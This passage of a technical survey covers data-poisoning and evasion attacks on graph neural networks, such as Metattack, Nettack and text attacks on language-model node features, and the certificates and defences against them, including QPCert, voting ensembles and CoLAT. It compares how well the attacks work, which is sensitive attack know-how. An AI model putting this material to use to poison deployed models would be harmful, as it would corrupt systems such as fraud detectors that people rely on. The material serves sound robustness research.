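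Only the first of these positions can support a claim that a defence works. SVD-GCN looked robust until someone spent three days attacking it, and a determined attacker who learned of the defence could do the same. The gray-box results are more useful for comparing the threats a particular system faces, provided the assumed knowledge is realistic for that system. For a fraud detector, an attacker who can see part of the graph and the detector's decisions is more plausible than one who has all the training labels.

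Full knowledge is also harder to justify for poisoning than for evasion, because a poisoning attacker cannot know a random seed that the learner draws after the attack. An architecture or a learning rate can leak, so a defence should not depend on hiding it. Unless the learner always reuses the same seed, a poisoning attack that works with one seed and fails with the others succeeds mostly by luck. A fair worst-case evaluation assumes that the attacker knows everything that exists at the time of the attack, and measures the damage over many training runs.

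## How much retraining changes an attack in practice

An attacker who wants to poison a GNN can differentiate through training, or attack a fixed model and hope that the same changes still work after retraining. Differentiating through training takes more computation, and is worthwhile only if altered edges can do much of their damage by changing the learned parameters, because an attack on a fixed model already covers the damage they do by changing the features that nodes receive.

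### Swapping the weights

In their 2019 paper, Zügner and Günnemann trained one model on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. They then ran each model on both graphs. The table shows accuracy (%).

| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 85 | 52 |
| Poisoned graph | 83 | 49 |

Changing a quarter of the edges lowers accuracy by only two percentage points if the model keeps its clean weights. Retraining on the altered graph lowers it by another 34. Using the poisoned weights on the clean graph recovers just three points, so a company that found and deleted the false edges after training would still have a bad model until it retrained.

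Zügner and Günnemann conclude that their attack, Metattack, works by derailing training from the start. This seems right for Metattack, although the evidence comes from one graph and a very large budget. Altered edges may not generally work this way, because Metattack chose these edges for their effect on a retrained model. Edges chosen against a fixed model behave very differently. In experiments by Geisler and colleagues, also on Cora-ML, changing only 10% of the edges raised a fixed GCN's misclassification rate by about 18 percentage points.

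The position of the flipped edges may explain why they barely affect the fixed model. Yoon and colleagues found that nearly all of Metattack's flips involve a labelled node. If that holds here, the 1,995 flips come to about seven for each of the 281 labelled nodes, more than the 5.68 edges an average node has. The unlabelled nodes would receive fewer than one flip each on average. Training would therefore use badly distorted neighbourhoods, while most test nodes would keep most of their original neighbours.

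### Reusing an evasion attack for poisoning

The opposite test is to retrain a model on edges chosen to attack a fixed model. The results vary a lot. When Yoon and colleagues chose the edges with projected gradient descent on Cora, the retrained GCN was as accurate as one trained on the clean graph.

Zügner and Günnemann had more success with Nettack, which they compared with Metattack. Nettack targets single nodes, so for each flip they picked a random unlabelled node and attacked it with Nettack, until 5% of the edges had changed. The surrogate stayed fixed throughout. These are the misclassification rates (%) on Citeseer after retraining.

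| Attack | GCN | Column network | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
| Nettack | 31.9 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Meta-Train | 30.3 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| Meta-Self | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.6 |

Nettack, the transferred attack, added 3.4 points of error against the GCN, slightly more than half the 6.1 points that Meta-Self added. But Nettack was stronger than Meta-Train, the variant of Metattack that maximises the training loss, against all three victim models. Differentiating through training therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack if the attack loss is poorly chosen. Against DeepWalk, Nettack was the strongest of the three attacks by a wide margin.

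Mujkanovic and colleagues rank alternating optimisation last, transferred evasion attacks above it, and attacks that differentiate through training at the top in almost every case. The last place of alternating optimisation is hard to reconcile with Yoon and colleagues' result, since an attack cannot do much worse than having no effect. How well an evasion attack transfers probably depends on its loss and settings. The top place of attacks that differentiate through training is better supported, because Metattack and Meta-PGD also dominated among the strongest poisoning attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues found on whole graphs.

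The ranking does not cover attacks on single nodes, where the only poisoning attacks tested were transferred evasion attacks. The most effective of these tries every possible flip at the target or one of its neighbours and keeps the best. For a target with five neighbours on Cora-ML, that means trying about 17,000 flips. This is quick with a fixed model, but would take nearly five hours if each flip required a second of retraining. A meta-gradient attack would need only one training run for each flip it makes, so the missing comparison would be fairly easy to run.

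For whole-graph attacks on small graphs, computing time is not a strong reason to avoid the bilevel problem. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that preparing a surrogate GCN on Cora took about a second. A 5% budget on Cora is 253 flips, so retraining for each one would take Metattack only a few minutes, plus the backward passes. Transfer can also be slow. Zügner and Günnemann's repeated Nettack attacks did not finish within three days on either Cora-ML or PolBlogs. On large graphs, the memory that meta-gradients need can force an attacker to use transfer.

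### The same edges before and after retraining

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* is the largest comparison of fixed and retrained models. It covers seven attacks, four undefended GNNs, nine defended ones and six graphs, though not every combination was feasible. Of its 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were for tuning the models and 98,960 were for testing the attacks.

The tests use six graphs. Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and the large OGB-arXiv are citation networks. Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. Each test attacks 50 nodes that the original model classifies correctly: ten each with the most edges, the fewest edges, the largest margins and the smallest margins, plus ten chosen at random. The attacker may change one to five edges per target. Except on OGB-arXiv, each result is the average of three runs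 on each of five random splits.

With one edge changed, Nettack's misclassification rate, averaged over the undefended models on the citation networks, rose from 27.76% before retraining to 32.48% afterwards. The paper calls this a relative increase of 4.72%, but the difference is 4.72 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. The average also hides a large difference between graphs. The rate rose from 26.65% to 32.56% on Cora and from 26.06% to 34.79% on Citeseer, but fell from 31.03% to 30.09% on PubMed. (Averaging the three starting rates gives 27.9%, slightly more than the published figure.)

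The same pattern appears for most attacks on a GCN. The table shows misclassification rates (%) before and after retraining for attacks that change one edge. GOttack is similar to Nettack but faster, and it considers fewer edges, which it selects by the structural roles of the nodes.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 → 33.5 | 28.1 → 36.4 | 33.7 → 34.1 |
| GOttack | 28.5 → 33.3 | 25.6 → 34.3 | 35.9 → 35.6 |
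| Fast Gradient Attack | 27.9 → 30.0 | 25.5 → 31.9 | 35.6 → 35.3 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 → 32.8 | 34.5 → 34.3 | 29.6 → 29.6 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 → 15.5 | 15.2 → 16.3 | 10.9 → 9.7 |

Individual runs varied by several points, so the smallest differences mean little. Still, retraining changed which attack looked best. PR-BCD did the most damage to the fixed GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but Nettack did more after retraining. Choosing a poisoning attack by testing on fixed models would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

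On OGB-arXiv, retraining made no difference to the strongest attack, SGA. The attacked GCN misclassified 36.67% of targets both before and after retraining. With five edges changed, the rate was 58.67% both times, and the averages also matched at every budget in between. These results come from a single split, and only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit.

Graph size is a plausible explanation. Cora and Citeseer have about 3,000 nodes each, of which 10% (about 300) are labelled, so a single edge can noticeably change what the model learns. PubMed has nearly 2,000 labelled nodes, so one edge should matter much less. The graphs also differ in other ways, and the benchmark did not vary size separately.

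The effect of retraining also depends on the victim. The Fast Gradient Attack, which uses a GCN as its surrogate, gave these misclassification rates (%) on Cora when it changed five edges.

| Victim | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 55.3 | 63.9 |
| PNA | 62.8 | 71.2 |
| GIN | 55.5 | 72.3 |

Retraining hardly affected the GCN but added 8 to 17 points on the other three models. Perhaps the GCN was already misclassifying nearly every target that five edges can change, since targets with many neighbours are very resistant. The choice of target matters far more than retraining. Under the three strongest attacks on fixed models, Cora nodes with one edge were misclassified 88% of the time, and nodes with 14 edges only 6%.

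None of the seven attacks differentiates through training. Six use a fixed GCN as the surrogate, without nonlinearities in the case of SGA, and L¹D-RND uses no model. The rates after retraining therefore measure how well evasion attacks transfer. A dedicated poisoning attack might do more damage by also finding edges like a–u in the five-node graph.

The transfer probably works well here because attacks on a single node usually change edges at that node. Changing such an edge alters the features the target receives, and the change remains after retraining. The target stays misclassified unless the new parameters compensate, as they did for b–t. In an attack on the whole graph, the learner also trains on many altered neighbourhoods and may learn parameters that reduce their effect.

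### Defended models

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that Nettack was more effective in evasion than in poisoning against defended models, the reverse of the result for undefended models. Averaged over all budgets on the citation networks, defences reduced its misclassification rate from 49.1% to 32.2% for evasion and from 53.6% to 23.56% for poisoning. The paper concludes that poisoning is generally easier to defend against.

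Its more detailed results make this doubtful. They give the average rate over all attacks for each defence and graph, with one edge changed. Of the 41 available combinations, 36 had a higher rate after retraining, two were unchanged and three fell by less than a percentage point. Even for GNNGuard, the most effective defence on the citation networks, the rate rose from 5.01% to 5.92%. On all three networks, Nettack by itself also did more damage to GNNGuard after retraining. These results cover only one edge change, so they do not directly contradict the lower average. But that average can be right only if poisoning becomes much less effective than evasion at larger budgets, which did not happen on undefended models.

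The sharpest increase was on Squirrel with the RUNG defence, which reduces the influence of edges between nodes with very different features. With one edge changed, the Fast Gradient Attack's misclassification rate rose from 1.87% before retraining to 20.53% after. On an undefended GCN, the same attack's rate rose only from 62.40% to 63.87%.

Part of the increase on RUNG may come from variation in training rather than the attacker's skill. The original model classified every target node correctly, but some only barely. If any small change to the graph slightly alters training, the new model will get some of these nodes wrong, whichever edge the attacker changed. The results fit this explanation, since all seven attacks did more damage to RUNG after retraining. Even L¹D-RND, which picks its edges partly at random, rose from 2.13% to 11.33%.

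The benchmark's procedure does not include a good control, such as changing an edge far from the target, retraining and counting the new errors. GOttack had the lowest rate after retraining, at 6.27%, so if the background rate of errors is similar for all attacks, it is probably no higher than about 6%. Of the Fast Gradient Attack's 20.53%, about 14 points would then be due to the attack itself.

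Retraining does not always produce new errors. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so the attacks could not affect the graph that the model used. The retrained model learned from effectively the same data, and the misclassification rate on the targets was exactly zero both before and after retraining.

### Features from language models

Most of these experiments use simple node features, such as a list of the words in a paper. Newer GNNs often use features that a language model produces from each node's text. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 such models, combining eight ways of producing features with three GNNs. They used six attacks on edges, including Nettack and Metattack, and three attacks on text.

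The next table shows misclassification rates (%) for a GCN before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. E5-Large is a language model with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on the node texts. Ogbn-products is a network of Amazon products, and Tape-arxiv23 contains computer science papers published in 2023 or later.

| Graph | Simple features | E5-Large features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.0 → 25.4 | 15.6 → 19.4 |
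| PubMed | 13.8 → 25.9 | 6.9 → 15.3 |
| Ogbn-products (part) | 34.1 → 36.2 | 15.0 → 16.8 |
| Tape-arxiv23 (part) | 42.3 → 49.0 | 26.9 → 30.0 |

The language model's features improved accuracy on every graph and reduced the damage. This is probably because they capture more information about a node's class from its own text, so misleading neighbours reduce accuracy less. Language models may have been trained on the older datasets, which could make them look more robust than they are. But the advantage also appeared on Tape-arxiv23, which is too recent to be in most of these models' training data.

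Metattack was much weaker here than in 2019. With simple features on Cora, changing 20% of the edges raised the error by 6.4 points, whereas Zügner and Günnemann's strongest variants raised it by 18 to 21 points on Cora-ML by changing 10%. The two studies use different versions of the network and different settings, and it is unclear which difference matters most. A single Metattack result is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous poisoning is in general.

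The text attacks are another case of transfer. Ma and colleagues took methods designed to fool a trained language model with typos, replaced words or rewritten sentences, and applied them to the training texts. They then trained GNNs on the resulting features, leaving the edges unchanged. With simple features, the strongest text attack lowered accuracy by at most 7.93% in relative terms, compared with 15.49% for Metattack. In some cases the altered text improved accuracy. None of these text attacks takes the GNN's training into account, so the results do not show that poisoning through text has to be weak.

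Adding text changes to Metattack did more damage in some cases than in others. On PubMed with E5-Large features, accuracy fell from 84.71% under Metattack alone to 77.08% when the attacker also rewrote sentences, an extra loss of 7.63 points. On Cora the extra loss was only 0.28 points.

Ma and colleagues write that they studied poisoning because it is more damaging than evasion, and they cite earlier work for this claim. They did not test it themselves, since they trained every attacked model on the altered data and never kept one fixed.

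### Is poisoning stronger than evasion?

Whether poisoning is stronger than evasion depends on the comparison. In the weight-swapping experiment, the same edges clearly do more damage after retraining if Metattack chose them. In the benchmark, edges chosen against a fixed model do modestly more damage after retraining on small graphs, and little or no more on PubMed and OGB-arXiv. Theory does not settle the question, because retraining is certain to help the learner only if the attacker and the learner use the same loss and training finds the exact minimum.

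A fairer test would compare the best poisoning attack with the best evasion attack at the same budget. The benchmark cannot do this because it has no dedicated poisoning attack. Nor can the summary of results by Mujkanovic and colleagues, where the budget is 5% of the edges for evasion but only 2.5% for poisoning. Erdogan and colleagues used equal budgets and got mixed results. Against a transductive GCN, evasion was stronger on Cora and poisoning was stronger on PubMed.

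Better evidence supports differentiating through training when an attacker has already decided to poison a small graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues' ranking supports this, and Metattack fails almost completely when it leaves out the parameter term. These studies don't measure how much the extra computation would improve attacks on a single node, where transfer already works well.

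## Guarantees against poisoning

Most of the evidence about poisoning so far comes from attacks, which can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Let θ*(G′) be the parameters that training returns on the graph G′. For any altered graph G₁ that an attacker tries,

L_atk(θ*(G₁); G₁) ≤ max_{G′ ∈ Φ(G)} L_atk(θ*(G′); G′) ≤ U

An attack computes the left side. If the result is small, the search found no damage, but the maximum in the middle can still be large. In the five-node graph, the retrained model still classifies the target correctly after the edge b–t is added, with a score of +0.24, but adding a–b instead lowers the score to −1.00. Someone who tested only b–t might wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

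A certificate needs a number U that the attacker's objective cannot exceed under any admissible change. Nobody can compute the true maximum for an ordinary GCN, because the bilevel problem is NP-hard in general and the training loss is not convex. QPCert, which Gosch and colleagues introduced in 2024, works around this by studying a model whose training is easier to describe and by accepting a bound somewhat above the true maximum. It covers an attacker who edits node features before training but does not change edges or labels.

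### From a wide network to a support vector machine

QPCert relies on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one node affects the score of another. If f_θ(i) is the network's score for node i, the kernel is

Q_ij = 𝔼_θ [ ∇_θ f_θ(i) · ∇_θ f_θ(j) ],

averaged over the random starting weights. The gradient ∇_θ f_θ(i) lists how much each weight affects node i. If two nodes have similar gradients, a training step that raises one score also raises the other. The model in the five-node graph has the score w·h_i and a single weight, so its gradient is h_i and the kernel is h_i h_j. Between the target and node b it equals 6 × (−2) = −12, so pushing b's score down pushes the target's score up.

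In an ordinary network, these gradients change during training. The wider the hidden layers, the less they change, and in the limit of infinite width Q stays constant. Suppose training minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the last layer's weights. The infinitely wide network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses Q to compare nodes. With m labelled nodes and labels yᵢ = ±1, the score of node t is

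p_t = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Q_ti,

where αᵢ is the influence of labelled node i. Training chooses the α's between 0 and a constant C to minimise

−Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Q_ij.

The inner problem now has only m unknowns and is convex, and the features enter it only through Q.

### From two levels to one

Let ŷ be the sign of the target's score before the attack. The attacker maximises −ŷ p_t after retraining, and the prediction is safe if this maximum is negative. To remove the inner problem, QPCert replaces it with its optimality conditions, as Mei and Zhu did for other learners. They have a simple form here. Let gᵢ = yᵢ pᵢ, which is large when the retrained model is confidently right about labelled node i. Then

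- αᵢ = 0 if gᵢ > 1,
- αᵢ = C if gᵢ < 1,
- αᵢ can take any value from 0 to C if gᵢ = 1.

Because the inner problem is convex, the α's that satisfy these conditions are exactly the ones that training could return. Each either-or choice can be expressed with a binary variable sᵢ ∈ {0, 1}. If uᵢ is the amount by which gᵢ exceeds 1, the constraints uᵢ ≤ M sᵢ and αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ) force either uᵢ or αᵢ to be zero. The constant M must be large enough not to exclude any solution. Checking this can be as hard as solving the bilevel problem, but here bounds on the kernel entries give a value of M that is large enough.

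Those limits come from the attacker's budget. The attacker controls certain nodes and may change each of their d features by at most δ. (QPCert also handles other ways of measuring the change.) The kernel depends on the features only through products xᵢ·xⱼ. If the attacker controls i but not j, the product can move by at most δ‖xⱼ‖₁, where ‖xⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in xⱼ. Control of both nodes adds δ‖xᵢ‖₁ + δ²d. For the linearised GCN with one hidden layer, the kernel is

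Q = 2 Â² X Xᵀ (Â²)ᵀ.

Because Â has no negative entries, substituting limits on XXᵀ into the formula gives a lower limit Q^L_ij and an upper limit Q^U_ij for every kernel entry. This step requires fixed edges, since flipping an edge would change Â.

The remaining obstacle is the product αⱼ Q_ij of two unknowns. QPCert replaces each product with a new variable Z_ij and requires

αⱼ Q^L_ij ≤ Z_ij ≤ αⱼ Q^U_ij.

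The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can find its exact optimum. With 20 labelled nodes, the program has 541 variables, 40 of them binary. QPCert certifies node t if the maximum of −ŷ Σᵢ yᵢ Z_ti is negative.

### Why a robust node can fail the test

The relaxation is safe because every real attack satisfies its constraints, with Z_ij = αⱼ Q_ij. The program's maximum is therefore at least as high as the attacker's true maximum. If the program's maximum is negative, no attack within the budget can succeed.

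But the program also allows combinations of kernel entries that no attacker could produce. Suppose a one-weight model has two labelled nodes, node 1 with h = 1 and label +1, and node 2 with h = 0.5 and label −1. With C = 1, both α's equal 1, so w = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The attacker can edit the target's features so that h_t lies anywhere between 1 and 3. The target's score is 0.5h_t, which is at least 0.5, so the target is robust. Its kernel entry with node 1 ranges from 1 to 3, and its entry with node 2 from 0.5 to 1.5. The program can set the first entry to 1 and the second to 1.5, although no single value of h_t gives both. The score then becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so QPCert fails to certify the target even though it is robust.

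### What QPCert certified

Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on the two largest classes of Cora-ML (1,235 nodes) and of Wiki-CS, a network of Wikipedia articles (4,660 nodes). Each graph had ten labelled nodes per class. They also used all seven classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes per class, and synthetic graphs of 200 nodes. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the clean model classifies correctly and that QPCert certifies.

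On both two-class graphs, QPCert certified some nodes even when the attacker could edit the features of every labelled node. The GNNs also had higher certified accuracy than a neural network that ignores the edges. When the attacker controlled 10% of the unlabelled nodes of two-class Cora-ML, nearly all the GNNs still had higher certified accuracy than that network for δ up to 0.1. This comparison is harder for the GNNs because a network that ignores the edges does not train on the unlabelled nodes, so the attack cannot affect what it learns. With seven classes and 5% of the unlabelled nodes under attack, only the linearised GCN still had higher certified accuracy.

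The linearised GCN may look more robust than the other models partly because the bounds on the kernel are tighter for linear models, so QPCert loses less when certifying it. On the synthetic graphs, Gosch and colleagues also ran an attack that differentiates through SVM training. The attack and the certificate nearly agreed for small δ, but the gap widened as δ grew. Nodes that were neither certified nor successfully attacked could be robust or vulnerable.

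QPCert typically took between a few seconds and a minute to certify one node of the two-class Cora-ML graph. With seven classes, it took between a minute and ten hours on two processors. The seven-class graph has 140 labelled nodes, so QPCert has to solve a program with 20,581 variables, 280 of them binary, once per class. It is therefore practical only when few nodes have labels.

### Exact answers for false labels

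If the attacker can change only labels, the relaxation is unnecessary. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so every Q_ij is a known number. The unknown products are now of the form z = αỹ, where the possibly false label ỹ is either −1 or 1. Four linear inequalities describe such a product exactly:

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹ) − α.

Setting ỹ = 1 forces z = α, and setting ỹ = −1 forces z = −α. Sabanayagam and colleagues use this to solve the bilevel problem exactly for the infinitely wide network. If a node fails their test, it really is vulnerable, and the solution contains the labels to flip.

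The next table gives the certified accuracies (%) of GNNs that classify Citeseer papers into six classes after training on 120 labels. The attacker may pick different labels to flip for each test node.

| Labels flipped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Linearised GCN | 65.3 | 35.3 | 9.3 | 0.7 |

A real attacker poisons the training data once and has to use the same false labels against every test node. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute the largest number of predictions that any single set of label flips can change, using 50 test nodes and 20 training labels from two-class Cora-ML. The table shows the share of a GCN's predictions, right or wrong, that are guaranteed not to change.

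| Labels flipped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions unchanged (%) | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |

An attacker can change the prediction for any one node with four flips, but no single set of four flips changes more than 56.4% of the predictions. Testing nodes individually would therefore have made the model appear to have no robustness to four flips.

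The plateau between three and six flips appeared on several graphs, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain it. A few flips may be enough to make a two-class model predict the same class almost everywhere, which would change about half of its predictions. Changing the rest would require nearly reversing what the model has learned.

The program for a single node has three binary variables per label in the two-class case, and more with more classes. Solving it for the whole test set took 4.2 hours on average and occasionally three days. With all seven classes of Cora-ML, the exact method was too slow even for one node at a time. A relaxed version took about 20 minutes per node, and on Citeseer its results almost always matched the exact ones.

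### How wide is wide enough?

Both certificates are proofs about infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has h units, the scores differ from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln h / √h, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the constants in such bounds for specific networks, so an engineer can't check whether a given GCN is wide enough.

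An experiment on images suggests that the difference between an infinite-width kernel and a real network can be large. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) designed backdoors for a real image classifier by using a kernel to predict the result of training. With ten poisoned images, the backdoor worked 72.1% of the time when they computed the kernel from the trained network's weights, but only 23.1% of the time when they used the infinite-width kernel. The second attack worked well on the kernel model it was designed for, so the infinite-width kernel probably predicted the real network's training less accurately. A certificate based on that kernel could therefore overstate or understate a real network's robustness.

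### Adversarial training against false labels

A learner who finds these certificates too slow or too idealised can try to train a more robust model without a proof. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, published such a method, called CoLAT. It starts from

min_θ max_{ỹ} Σ_{i ∈ V_L} ℓ(f_θ(G)ᵢ, ỹᵢ), with at most k labels changed,

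where ℓ is the cross-entropy for one node. Instead of solving this problem, CoLAT repeats the following steps:

1. Train the classifier on the current labels.
2. Train a second GNN, the detector, to give neighbours similar embeddings if they share a label and different embeddings if they don't.
3. Score each labelled node by how badly its embedding fits those of its neighbours, and select the k worst.
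4. Give each selected node the label, other than its current one, that the classifier finds least likely.

This can also repair the training data. If there are only two classes and an attacker has already flipped a node's label, flipping it again restores the correct label.

The inner maximisation seems tractable as written, although Bissessur and colleagues call it intractable. With θ fixed, the loss is a sum with one term per node, so ranking the nodes by how much a false label would raise their terms and taking the top k solves it exactly. They avoid ranking by loss because a high loss may mark a node that is merely difficult. This is reasonable, but it makes CoLAT a heuristic rather than an approximation with a known error.

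In the reported experiments, CoLAT consistently outperforms existing defences against three published attacks, all of which use a linear or kernel surrogate for the GNN to select which labels to poison. The results are useful evidence about those attacks, but they do not bound the damage an adaptive attacker could do, for example by flipping labels only where the neighbours' labels would hide the change.

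### Noise and voting

A learner can also choose a training procedure that makes robustness easier to prove. In randomised smoothing, the learner adds random noise to the data, trains a model, repeats this many times and uses the most common prediction. Suppose there are two classes and the noise flips each label with probability 0.4. A single false label makes any noisy dataset at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before. If 70% of the models predict class A when the labels are clean before noise is added, then with one false label at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 45% can predict class B, so the final prediction is still A. With two false labels the limit rises to 67.5%, so A is no longer guaranteed.

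The learner has to estimate the 70% from a finite number of runs, so most smoothing certificates hold only with high probability. The only smoothing certificate for node classification in Gosch and colleagues' 2024 overview covers injected nodes.

Ensembles use a vote instead of noise. Levine and Feizi introduced this method for images in 2021. The learner divides the training data into k parts and trains one model on each. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote. If 55 of 80 models vote for the winning class and 20 for the runner-up, each change can reduce the lead of 35 by at most two, so the prediction stays the same after any 17 changes. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 models achieved a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels.

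Both methods work with finite-width networks of any architecture, and the proof does not involve the bilevel problem. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed model or the ensemble, not the single GCN that a company may already be using. It can also greatly underestimate robustness, since the proof assumes that an attacker completely controls every model whose data they touch.

### A certificate for edges

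The features-only and labels-only certificates do not cover changes to edges, the most common attack on graphs. In 2026, Gosch and colleagues extended voting to edges with ST-GPA. The method assigns each edge to one model using a fixed function of the features of the edge's two endpoints. Adding or removing an edge therefore affects only one model and leaves the other edges' assignments unchanged. Each model also uses only its own edges when making predictions, so the guarantee covers an edge's effect during both training and prediction.

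Graphs are a poor fit for this scheme because they are sparse. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges among 800 models leaves each with about ten edges for 2,810 nodes. Labels become too scarce with even fewer models. With 843 labels divided among 80 models, a plain ensemble of GCNs classified only about 40% of nodes correctly, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN.

ST-GPA therefore generates the data each model lacks. To add edges, it trains a first GNN on the model's few real edges and uses it to predict every node's class. It then connects the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the enlarged graph. To add labels, it spreads the known labels along the edges and then adds a GNN's most confident predictions. The generated data come only from the model's own share of the real data, so one poisoned edge or label still affects at most one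 vote.

Any certificate against edge poisoning has to beat the trivial baseline of a neural network that ignores the edges. False edges cannot affect such a network, and it classifies 74.0% of nodes correctly on Cora-ML and 73.1% on PubMed. According to Gosch and colleagues, PGNNCert, a voting method from 2025, falls below this baseline on every graph they tried. ST-GPA exceeds it only slightly, with an accuracy of around 76% without an attack, and its certified accuracy falls from there as the number of changed edges grows. Even a unanimous vote of 800 models covers at most 400 changed edges, about the same as the 5% budget that attackers often get on Cora-ML.

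The gain is larger for labels, where no such trivial defence exists. ST-GPA usually restores accuracy to between 70% and 80%. On two-class Cora-ML with 5% of the labels flipped, its certified accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 68.7% for the exact method. With 10% flipped, the figures were 36.2% for ST-GPA and 32.6% for the exact method. A cautious certificate can give a higher certified accuracy than an exact one because the two cover different models, and the ensemble may be more robust than the single wide network.

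Certifying against false edges and false labels together is harder. On the smaller graphs, only about ten models are feasible, which leaves almost no guarantee against even one change. The method also assumes that most edges join nodes of the same class, and on synthetic graphs it began to help when about 60% of edges did. That assumption may not hold in fraud detection, because fraudsters deliberately connect to honest users. Inventing edges is too slow for graphs as large as arXiv, though the label certificate scales to that size.

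It is unclear how much robustness the edge certificate misses. Gosch and colleagues attacked an ensemble of 800 models with edges that Meta-PGD had chosen against an ordinary GCN, and accuracy barely changed. The true robustness could be well above the certified level, or the attack could have failed because it was designed for a different model. Testing this would require an attack that accounts for how the ensemble divides the edges and votes, and nobody has built one yet.
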